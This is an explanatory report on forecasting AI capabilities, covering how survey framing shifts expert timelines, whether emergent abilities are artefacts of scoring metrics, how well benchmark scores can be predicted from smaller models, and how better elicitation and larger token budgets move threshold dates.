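Five of the remaining eight milestones also had clearly later forecasts when people gave probabilities instead of years. For world-class poker, for instance, the 90% date was only 5.5 years away, but the probability within ten years was 70%. In total, forecasts were later for 20 of the 32 milestones and earlier for 4 when people gave probabilities. People who gave years expected 28 of the milestones to be at least 50% likely within ten years, while people who gave probabilities expected this of only 16.

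Levermore (2023), who scored the forecasts, had already objected to the word "consistently" after checking ten milestones and finding five later, three equal and two earlier. One of the five, speech transcription, should have been counted as earlier, so the correct count is four later, three equal and three earlier.

Levermore's scores are also the nearest thing to a test of which framing is more accurate. They cover only the people who gave years, because the first date in the other framing was still more than three years away. Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened by February 2023, when the forecasts implied about 9, and calculated a Brier score of 0.21. Making every forecast 1.5 times later worsened the score to about 0.27, and making them 1.5 times sooner worsened it to 0.29. The people who gave probabilities tended to expect later dates, so the worse score for later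 forecasts is slight evidence that theirs were less accurate.

This evidence is weak, though. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest of the stated probabilities, so a milestone with a 10% date at five years and a 50% date at ten counted as 10% in between. A small shift in the dates could therefore move a forecast from 10% to 50%. Someone who gave every milestone a 31% probability, the share that came true, would also have scored 0.21, although nobody could have known that share in advance. A better comparison has been possible since the middle of 2026, when the ten years ended. The median probabilities for ten years add up to about 13 milestones, so if well over 13 had been reached by then, that would favour the people who gave years.

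A survey on a different subject found no overall gap between the two framings. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey that asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, such as seeing or feeling pain. Some respondents gave probabilities for 2024, 2034 and 2100, and others gave years for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. After a distribution was fitted to each person's answers, the median dates did not differ significantly between the framings (*p* = 0.88).

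In the raw answers, AI researchers who gave probabilities were more confident about the near date and less confident about the distant one than those who gave years. The median years given for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance were 2030, 2050 and 2100. A straight line between the first two gives 18% for 2034, whereas the median researcher who gave probabilities answered 25%. For 2100, the figures were 90% from those who gave years and 70% from those who gave probabilities. Part of the difference for 2100 arises because people who gave years could not answer "never", as Dreksler and colleagues point out. AI researchers put the chance of never at 29% on average, and anyone who believes that cannot name a year by which the chance reaches 90%.

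### Why the framing might matter

The most familiar explanation is that people pay too little attention to the length of the period. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman expected forecasters to make this mistake, and research by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers found that they did. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe a test in which forecasters estimated the chance that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would fall within three months or within six. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six. If the risk was constant, a 40% chance over three months implies 1 − 0.6² = 64% over six. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, did better. They gave 15% for three months and 24% for six, compared with the 28% that a constant risk implies.

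When people who make this mistake give probabilities, their curve is too flat, with probabilities that are too high for near dates and too low for distant ones. The answers about subjective experience have this shape, and the 2016 milestones roughly do too. For six milestones, people asked for a year gave a median of ten years for a 90% chance, while the group asked for probabilities put the chance by ten years at between 40% and 70%. For fifteen other milestones, the median was ten years for a 50% chance, and the group asked for probabilities gave less than 50% for seven, exactly 50% for five and more than 50% for three. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* also describes the curves as a little flatter when people are given fixed years and asked for probabilities. It adds that workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, showed the same bias as the experts.

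The HLMI forecasts fit this explanation less well. In 2023, respondents asked for years put the chance of HLMI at 10% within 5 years and 50% within 20, which implies about 23% within 10 years. Those asked for probabilities put it at 10% within 10 years. Their curve was lower at the near date as well as the distant ones, so something else must have made their forecasts later.

That could be anchoring, the tendency of an answer to stay close to a number in the question. Respondents may take the years on the form as the range in which the event might reasonably happen, so someone who sees 10, 20 and 40 years might treat 10 as "early" and give it a low probability whatever the event. The other framing has no years to anchor on, but asking for a 90% date may imply that the event will almost certainly happen at some point. Respondents to the 2023 survey could reject that implication by typing "never",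 which the researchers recorded as 100 million years. To test for anchoring, a survey would need to give different sets of years to different people. AI Impacts used the same years for HLMI in all three surveys, so its results can't show whether anchoring is the cause.

People also use probabilities loosely. Comerford and Robinson (2017), in *Die-by framing both lengthens and shortens life*, describe a large American survey that asks people for their chance of living to 75. In 2006, 43% of the answers were exactly 0%, 50% or 100%. Only 37% of the people who answered 50% went on to say that dying before 75 and living past it were equally likely. An answer of 50% may often mean "no idea", and 0% may mean "unlikely". The median AI researcher in 2023 gave full automation a 0% chance within ten years, and it's hard to know how literally to take that.

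Research on life expectancy shows how unstable such answers can be. Payne and colleagues asked some people for the chance that they would live to certain ages and others for the chance that they would die by those ages. The "die by" answers implied lives 8.6 years shorter. One proposed explanation is that each wording makes people think of reasons for the outcome it mentions. Comerford and Robinson later repeated the comparison with 417 British residents and found a gap of six years in the same direction. When they asked for a single age instead of probabilities, the gap reversed, and the "die by" answers implied lives three years longer. The reversal also appeared in a representative sample of 2,000 Britons.

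The parallel with AI is loose because "live to" and "die by" are opposite outcomes, while the AI surveys kept the event the same and changed only whether people supplied a year or a probability. If mentioning an outcome makes it seem likelier, asking for the probability of HLMI by a given year should have produced earlier dates, not later ones. Wu, Stevens and Thorp, whose work Comerford and Robinson also discuss, provide a closer match. They kept the "live to" wording, compared answers given as ages with answers given as probabilities, and found "very low consistency" between them. People seem to construct much of the answer when they hear the question, so changing the format can change the answer even when the logic stays the same.

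### A number for 2026 and a date for eight hours

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel provides a test with a measurable quantity. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answered several questions, including one on artificial general intelligence with a multi-part definition. They also forecast progress on METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, for which the record at the start was 1.5 hours.

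One question asked for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026, and another asked when an AI would reach 8 hours. The experts' median for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes

log₂(3.4 / 1.5) ≈ 1.18 doublings.

There were about 8.4 months left in the year, so the doubling time is 8.4 / 1.18 ≈ 7.1 months. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes another 1.23 doublings, or 8.8 months at the same pace, which gives a date of September 2027. But the median expert gave 2030 as the year by which 8 hours was 50% likely. The table gives the same calculation for the other groups. Its last row shows how slow the doubling would have to be after 2026 for both medians to be right. Those values are ranges because the date could fall anywhere in the year.

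| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median horizon for the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Implied doubling time in 2026 | 7.1 months | 6.9 months | 8.4 months |
| 8 hours at that pace | September 2027 | September 2027 | December 2027 |
| Median date for 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Doubling time needed after 2026 | 29–39 months | 10–20 months | 85–93 months |

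The experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same forecasts for the end of 2026, but their dates for reaching 8 hours were two years apart. The public's median for 2026 was only slightly lower than the experts', but its date for 8 hours was seven years later. Anyone who saw only the dates would wrongly conclude that the groups disagreed strongly about the current pace of AI.

The direction of the mismatch is also surprising, because people who gave years in the AI Impacts surveys expected things sooner than people who gave probabilities. Here the question that asked for a year produced the later answer. The two comparisons differ, since the panellists gave a number of hours for the fixed date instead of a probability. Still, this result makes it harder to believe that asking for years generally makes forecasts earlier.

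The simplest innocent explanation for the mismatch is that the panellists expected progress to slow down, perhaps because companies would run short of computing power or longer tasks would prove harder to learn. This is quite plausible for the superforecasters, whose forecasts would require the doubling time to lengthen to between 10 and 20 months. The experts' forecasts would require progress to become at least four times slower, starting almost as soon as 2026 ended. Their forecast for 2026 itself implied little slowdown, since its doubling time of 7.1 months is close to the historical one.

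Another possible explanation, though weaker than it sounds, is that the medians come from different distributions, one over hours and one over dates, so a line drawn through one need not meet the other. A record can't fall, so anyone who thinks the record is at least 50% likely to have reached 8 hours by some date must put their 50% date for 8 hours no later than that. If the same people answered both questions coherently, their median forecast for the record would therefore pass 8 hours at their median date. This holds even if they disagree about the pace. If every panellist expected steady doubling from 1.5 hours, the one with the median pace would be in the middle on both questions, and the answers would match.

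The panellists may also have doubted that anyone could measure an 8-hour horizon, given how few long tasks METR has. With the illustrative slope of 0.6 from the first section, an 80% horizon of 8 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, far above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements. A panellist could reasonably expect AI to reach the threshold well before METR could confirm it. But the superforecasters faced the same difficulty and still answered 2028.

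Finally, the two questions may not have meant the same thing. In the institute's summary, the second question is about 80% success on tasks that take an expert "8 hours or more". Read literally, this includes tasks much longer than 8 hours, so an AI with an 80% horizon of exactly 8 hours would fall short. How much of the mismatch this explains depends on how the panellists read the question. The published medians can't distinguish a misreading from an expected slowdown or plain inconsistency, but a follow-up question about the horizon at the end of 2027 and 2028 would help considerably.

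On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours would be right only if the record rose by less than 10% in almost eight months. If the record instead doubled every 7.1 months, the experts' own pace, it would reach 8 hours around the end of February 2027.

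## Whether abilities appear suddenly, and how the metric decides

Projecting a trend to a threshold works only if current scores help predict later ones. For some abilities of language models, they have seemed not to. Successively larger models did no better than guessing at a task, and then a still larger one did well, a pattern researchers call emergence. If emergence is common, a forecaster who sees only near-zero scores can't tell whether models will cross the threshold in months or decades. Much of the apparent suddenness comes from how tests are scored, but researchers have been arguing since 2022 about how much.

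### The claim of 2022

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an emergent ability as one that "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They collected published results and plotted each model's score against the computation used to train it. Scores typically stayed flat at the level of guessing and then rose steeply.

One of the clearest examples was a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until they had 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and versions of Google's LaMDA until they had 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

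A flat performance curve can mislead people about what larger models can do. GPT-3 did not beat chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even at its largest size of 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause and proposed trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, simply by being larger, at 540 billion parameters. But flat curves don't always rise with size, and performance on dozens of other tasks in the same collection stayed flat even for the largest versions of GPT-3 and PaLM.

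Wei and colleagues thought these sizes could fall, since better training data could give smaller models the same abilities. They also suspected that scoring could hide gradual progress. On six of the tasks, the probability that small models gave to the correct answer was already rising while their scores were still near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

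### All-or-nothing marking

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, developed the suspicion about marking into a general explanation. Imagine a task with *L* steps, and a model that gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If the marker gives credit only when every step is right, the chance of success is

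P(success) = *p*^*L*.

For a task with 50 steps, this gives the following results.

| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 60% |

A deadline question with a threshold of 50% would resolve No for a model that gets each step right 98% of the time and Yes for one that does so 99% of the time. The crossing point is 98.6%. The earlier improvement from 90% to 95% is five times as large in percentage points, but the question would resolve No both before and after it.

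The explanation also needs a reason to expect *p* itself to rise smoothly. Here Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo relied on scaling laws, the finding that a model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as the model grows. With *N* parameters and positive constants *c* and *α*, they took the error per token to be (*c*/*N*)^*α*. This error is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right token, so the chance of getting *L* tokens right is

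P(success) ≈ exp(−*L*(*c*/*N*)^*α*).

It stays close to zero for small models and then climbs, although nothing sudden happens to the error.

How fast the success rate climbs depends on how fast the error per step falls. If the error starts at 10% and halves at regular intervals, success on the 50-step task goes from 0.5% to 8%, 28%, 53%, 73% and 86%. Going from 10% success to 90% takes about four and a half halvings, and nearly the same number for a task of 5,000 steps, so a longer task delays the rise without making it faster. The rise therefore isn't instantaneous even under all-or-nothing marking, and the published curves look sharper partly because they had few points. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo could query GPT-3 in four sizes, the largest of which had 26 times as many parameters as the next. Small tests also make the rise look sharper, because a model with a 0.5% success rate has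 about a 60% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test and appearing to have no ability at all.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used GPT-3's arithmetic to test whether the choice of metric explains apparent jumps in ability. When four- or five-digit answers had to be exactly right, accuracy seemed to jump with model size. When the same answers were scored by token edit distance, roughly the number of tokens that would have to change to correct the answer, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smaller models scored above chance on exact answers, and accuracy fell with answer length *L* roughly as *p*^*L* predicts, where *p* is the probability of getting each token right.

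"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, the collection of over 200 tests from which Wei and colleagues took many of their examples. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One requires an exact match with the correct text, and the other gives a point only if the model ranks the correct option highest. Both are natural ways to mark a question with a right answer, and the 92% figure doesn't take into account how many tests use them. It is therefore weaker evidence than the arithmetic result, where only the marking changed.

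In practice, zero scores still hide the smooth trend. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, proposed PassUntil, which keeps sampling answers until one passes, so it can measure success rates far too low for an ordinary test to detect. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), PassUntil makes a model's chance of solving a given problem predictable from smaller models.

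### Jumps that survive a finer metric

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that some jumps remain under a finer metric, so marking does not explain all of them. The team plotted scores against pre-training loss instead of model size. This loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in its training text. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

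On eight of the datasets, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, and then climbed. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability the models assigned to the correct option, and the turning point remained.

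They also tried the Brier score, this time applied to the model's probabilities for the answer options instead of to a forecaster's. It had started improving before the loss reached 2.2, but that improvement did not reflect any knowledge of the answers. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% has a Brier score, summed over the options, of

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

A model that starts out confidently wrong can improve its Brier score to 0.75 just by becoming less confident. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappear when measured with the Brier score, but some of that smooth improvement may also have come from lower confidence rather than better answers.

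The turning point on MMLU may have little to do with knowledge, however. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that attributes the jump to models learning the multiple-choice format. A model that knows a good deal of history and law still scores at chance if it hasn't learned to pick a letter. On the two mathematics datasets, Du and colleagues gave credit only for exact answers, so all-or-nothing marking could explain those jumps. Their results are good evidence that some curves do turn sharply, but much weaker evidence that understanding arrives suddenly.

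A loss threshold would be very useful to forecasters if they knew it in advance, because loss is fairly predictable. But they can identify the threshold only after some model has passed it. The value of 2.2 also applies only to that training text and that way of dividing it into tokens.

In some simpler cases, small models cannot have an ability at all, whatever the metric. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, cannot solve without a minimum number of layers.

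### Luck in training

Most scaling curves use one training run at each model size. Zhao and colleagues instead trained many small transformers at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they used 200 seeds at each size, trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models generalising well and others failing.

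As the models got larger, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs rose much more gradually. Someone who trained a single model at each size would probably see a sudden breakthrough, and with a different seed might see it at a different size. Successful and failed runs still formed two separate clusters when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact answers with a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing marking had not created the clusters. The chance of success also rose abruptly once, when models went from two layers to three and success first became possible.

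They found a similar pattern on MMLU using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models. Training such models hundreds of times would cost too much, so they reset part of each model at random and trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models, which had half a billion parameters, scored near zero because they failed to answer in the right format. At 10%, some stayed near zero and others scored 25% or more, where 25% is the level of guessing. Above 20%, all 80 reached about that level. The models with 1.5 billion parameters already did so at 10%. The experiment therefore mostly tests whether models learn the answer format, and resetting part of a trained model only approximates training one from scratch.

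*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for a jump inside the model. The paper covers five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten models solved it by the end of training, while some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied from seed to seed.

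For a given model, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. For most of the 143,000-step training run, the copies were 1,000 steps apart, so the rise took less than 1% of the training. The *p*^*L* argument does not explain this jump in a continuous measure.

Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer decides which earlier tokens to use when it predicts the next one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own pattern. The important heads spread their attention almost evenly just before the jump and focused on the tokens needed for copying the sequence just after it. To test whether this change caused the new ability, the researchers took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later copy of the model and imposed them on the earlier one. The earlier copy could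 then do the task about as well as the later one.

An abrupt change can still be predictable. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula for when induction heads, a kind of attention head that continues patterns from earlier in the text, form during training:

*U* = e^*α* *B*^*β* *C*^*γ*,

where *U* is the number of training updates before they appear, *B* is the number of text samples in each update and *C* is the length of each sample. The fitted values are about −0.47 for *β* and −0.59 for *γ*, so doubling the length of the samples brings the heads about a third earlier, counted in updates. The formula fits closely, with an R² of 0.97. Fitting it required many small training runs in which the heads had already formed, however, and nobody has such data for an ability that no model has yet shown.

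All these models are tiny by current standards, and the skills are simple. A benchmark like FrontierMath also draws on many skills, and if each appears at its own random time, the average score can rise smoothly. Sudden jumps therefore matter most for deadline questions about one narrow ability.

### Predicting scores from smaller models

Even without a jump, benchmark scores are harder to predict than loss. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025) studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They found that one reason is that the score depends on whether the correct option gets a higher probability than a few specific wrong ones. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 10% and the most likely wrong one 8%. A larger model might give them 15% and 16%,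 and so get the question wrong even though it gives the correct option a higher probability than the smaller model did. Forecasting the score therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options as well, and these fluctuate more than the loss does.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined the 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, scores were noisy, had no trend, got worse with scale, changed direction or rose suddenly. The details of the test also affected the results. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, scores rose and fell in one research group's results but followed a clean trend in another's. The two groups had used different model designs and numbers of answer options, among other things.

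Researchers at Apple got much better results. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and predicted scores on twelve benchmarks directly from training computation. Their formula is

−log *Q* = *A*/*C*^*α*,

where *Q* is accuracy (adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests), *C* is the amount of computation, and *A* and *α* are constants for each benchmark. It has the same form as the formula for a many-step task above, with computation in place of parameters. They fitted it to smaller models and then predicted models with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error was 2 percentage points, ranging from half a point on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 points on GSM8K.

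These results conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues trained every model the same way and fitted the formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above guessing. They therefore predicted how an ability grows once it is visible, when most of the uncertainty about emergence is gone. More flexible methods also help with irregular curves. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to continue the scaling curves of open models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve.

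Predicting an ability before it appears is much harder. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to do this by fine-tuning small models, which means training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models rise above chance at a higher loss than models that see only a few examples in their instructions, and more fine-tuning data raises that loss further. Snell and colleagues measured this shift for several amounts of data, then extrapolated back to almost none to predict the loss at which models without fine-tuning would rise above chance.

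They used models with 3 billion parameters to predict when models with 7 and 13 billion would rise above chance. The method gave correct warnings with up to 4.3 times less computation than the ability needed on MMLU and 3.9 times less on GSM8K, but it needed about half the computation on CommonsenseQA and on CoLA, a test of grammar. If developers quadrupled their training computation every year, a warning at a quarter of the computation would give forecasters about a year's notice. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the computation, but smaller models already had some success on those problems. Results on individual problems were less regular, and models sometimes got worse at one of them as they grew.

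Snell and colleagues also used their method to predict that a LLaMA 2 model would begin to succeed on APPS, a hard programming benchmark, at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this prediction. Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved almost none of the problems, and the largest, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.16%. Even a correct forecast of this kind gives only a size, and someone would still have to forecast when a company will build and release a model that large.

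Predictions based on training computation are also less useful for finished products. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training after pre-training can change scores substantially even when pre-training computation stays the same. Most deadline questions are about products that have had a lot of this later training.

### When the jump comes from the metric

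The right deadline question depends on what causes the jump. If all-or-nothing marking causes it, forecasters should project a smoother underlying measure, such as accuracy per step, and convert the result into a score. Projecting the score directly gives the wrong forecast. In the earlier 50-step task, if the error per step halves every year and the scores so far are 0.5% and 8%, extending a straight line through them gives about 15% for next year, but the score will be 28%. A forecaster who trusted the line would confidently and wrongly answer No when asked whether the score will reach 25% by then.

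A low score may also mean that the threshold is close. A model that scores 8% on a multi-step task would pass 50% if its error rate per step halved twice. But this reasoning works only if someone has found a smoother measure that is improving, because a score near zero could equally come from a model that is making no progress on one essential step.

### When the jump is in the model

If a model either has an ability or lacks it, a yes-or-no question loses little information. For example, 30% of training runs at the next scale might learn a skill and score about 80%, while the others score about 5%. The probability of a yes would then be 30% for any threshold between roughly 10% and 70%, so the exact threshold hardly matters. A forecast of the average score would be 27.5%, a score the model almost certainly won't get.

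The probability of a yes depends on how many attempts the question's wording allows. If the question is about one company's next model, the probability is 30%. If it is about any AI, and three companies each train a model with an independent 30% chance, the probability is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Past scores near zero provide little information about either figure. Fine-tuning experiments or repeated small training runs would be more informative, but forecasters outside the companies rarely have access to them.

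### When only the whole task is useful

A smooth measure doesn't always capture what people want to know. GPT-3's arithmetic may improve steadily when measured by token edit distance, but an invoice with one wrong digit is still wrong. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability that looks sudden under a yes-or-no metric should still count as emergent if a finer metric shows steady progress. For forecasting, that label matters less than how the ability will be used. Snell and colleagues point out that in many practical and policy settings, the metric people care about may be discontinuous.

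Small gains per step can make a big difference to the length of task a model can finish. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the *p*^*L* formula around to get the number of steps *H* that a model can complete with probability *s*:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

With the required success rate *s* at 50%, a model that is 99% accurate per step can finish a task of 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate can finish a task of 693. On a test of single steps, the second model would score only 0.9 percentage points higher.

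A real model's accuracy can change from step to step, as Sinha and colleagues also showed. They gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in, so the models needed neither planning nor outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 steps. Part of the reason was that mistakes led to more mistakes. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier steps, later accuracy fell. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reason before answering, and one of these, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps. The simple formula is therefore a rough guide, and measuring accuracy on whole tasks is safer than estimating it from single steps.

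Asking about a threshold makes sense when reaching it changes something for the user, but different users need different levels of success. The table applies the formula to the 50-step task and assumes that the error per step halves every 7 months, which corresponds to METR's historical doubling time for time horizons.

| What the user needs | Success on the whole task | Error per step | Months after the first row |
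|---|---|---|---|
| A correct result now and then, because checking is cheap and failures do no harm | 8% | 5% | 0 |
| A correct result half the time | 50% | 1.4% | 13 |
| A correct result almost every time, without checking | 99% | 0.02% | 56 |

A programmer with automatic tests might be happy with the 8% model, which needs about 13 attempts for each success. Someone who wants to leave the AI in charge of payments would have to wait more than four years longer. A question that uses 50%, the usual threshold for a time horizon, gives both of them the wrong date.

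Question writers can avoid much of this by starting from the decision the forecast is meant to inform and stating in the resolution criteria how many attempts the AI gets, who checks the results and how often it has to succeed. Some events don't need a chosen percentage. For example, "Will an AI prove this theorem by the end of next year?" has a natural threshold because a proof checker either accepts a complete proof or rejects it. A benchmark score of 85% is a natural threshold only if someone plans to act differently at 85% than at 84%.

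## How better testing moves the date

A model's score can rise after its training has ended. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in tests by the ARC Prize Foundation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, when it used the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% when it used a more powerful set of tools. A question about whether a model will score 90% by a deadline could resolve yes or no, depending on which result its resolution criteria accept.

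Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing budget and further training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score on a test and its score with the best known elicitation. If capability rises by *b* per month, closing a gap of size *g* brings the crossing date forward by *g*/*b* months. For a time horizon that doubles every 7 months, closing a gap of two doublings brings the date forward by 14 months.

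### What a tester can change

Testers can most easily change the prompt, for example by adding a few solved problems or asking the model to reason step by step. They can also give the model tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code, along with agent software (often called a scaffold or harness) that lets the model use them. The simplest agent software runs a loop in which the model takes an action, receives the result and chooses the next action. Testers can also allow several attempts and pick the best answer, or let the model think for longer, though both cost more. Those with enough access can fine-tune the model on suitable examples.

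*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures such methods on a common scale, the compute-equivalent gain. This is how many times more training computation a model would need to reach the same score without the improvement. For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3's training had taken about 20 times as much computation, so the gain was more than 20.

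| Improvement | Where it helped | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost per answer compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Language understanding | More than 26 | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Many benchmarks | More than 9 | 10 times |
| Training to use tools | Facts, mathematics, dates | More than 20 | The same |
| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Mathematics | More than 26 | 200 times |
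| Training to follow instructions | Following instructions | More than 3,900 | The same |

Most of the improvements studied had a gain above 5, meaning they helped as much as increasing training computation more than fivefold, and many had a gain above 20. The fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training computation. If developers quadrupled their training computation every year, a gain of 5 would equal about 14 months of progress and a gain of 20 about 26 months.

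These figures apply only to particular benchmarks, however. A calculator helps a model with arithmetic and little else, while more training tends to help with most tasks. Davidson and colleagues also took their numbers from other papers and had little confidence in any single number. Testers can no longer get many of these gains, because developers now train their models to reason step by step and use tools before release.

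An early experiment by METR (2024) suggests that further training by the developer improves a model's performance more than better tools and prompts do. On 195 tasks for AI agents, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, after training it to follow instructions and hold conversations, succeeded 30% of the time. METR then added better tools, new prompts and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. Success rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

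Two ready-made open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one, so a poor setup can also lower a model's score. METR still expected substantial room for improvement, partly because it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited public service.

### Larger computing budgets

More recent evidence concerns how much computation a model may use on a task. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, measures time horizons on cybersecurity tasks. Its *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the best models' 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

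That is a gain of log₂(14/2) ≈ 2.8 doublings. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of 4.7 months, estimated in February 2026, for horizons measured with the smaller limit. At that pace, tests with the smaller limit would take another 13 months to show a 14-hour horizon. Both the 14-hour horizon and the 4.7-month doubling time are rough. The longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours, so the horizon is an extrapolation, and the newest models have exceeded the trend.

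A low token limit matters most for long tasks, because the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a person. In one of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a limit below 30 million tokens. Every model would have failed with a limit of 2.5 million.

The token limit also affects the apparent pace of progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper with the larger limit. Even from the same starting point, a threshold 16 months away on the smaller-limit trend would be only 10 months away on the steeper one. AISI keeps the smaller limit for its regular measurements because it makes models comparable over time, and because without it the success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

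Long runs don't have to be very expensive. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and under $60 at most. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The total cost adds up, though, because a good estimate needs many tasks and several runs of each. At $10 a run, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 for one model.

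The benefit varies a lot between subjects. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks with much larger limits than testers normally use. The table shows the average gain beyond the usual limit.

| Benchmark | Usual limit | Larger limit | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 |
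| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
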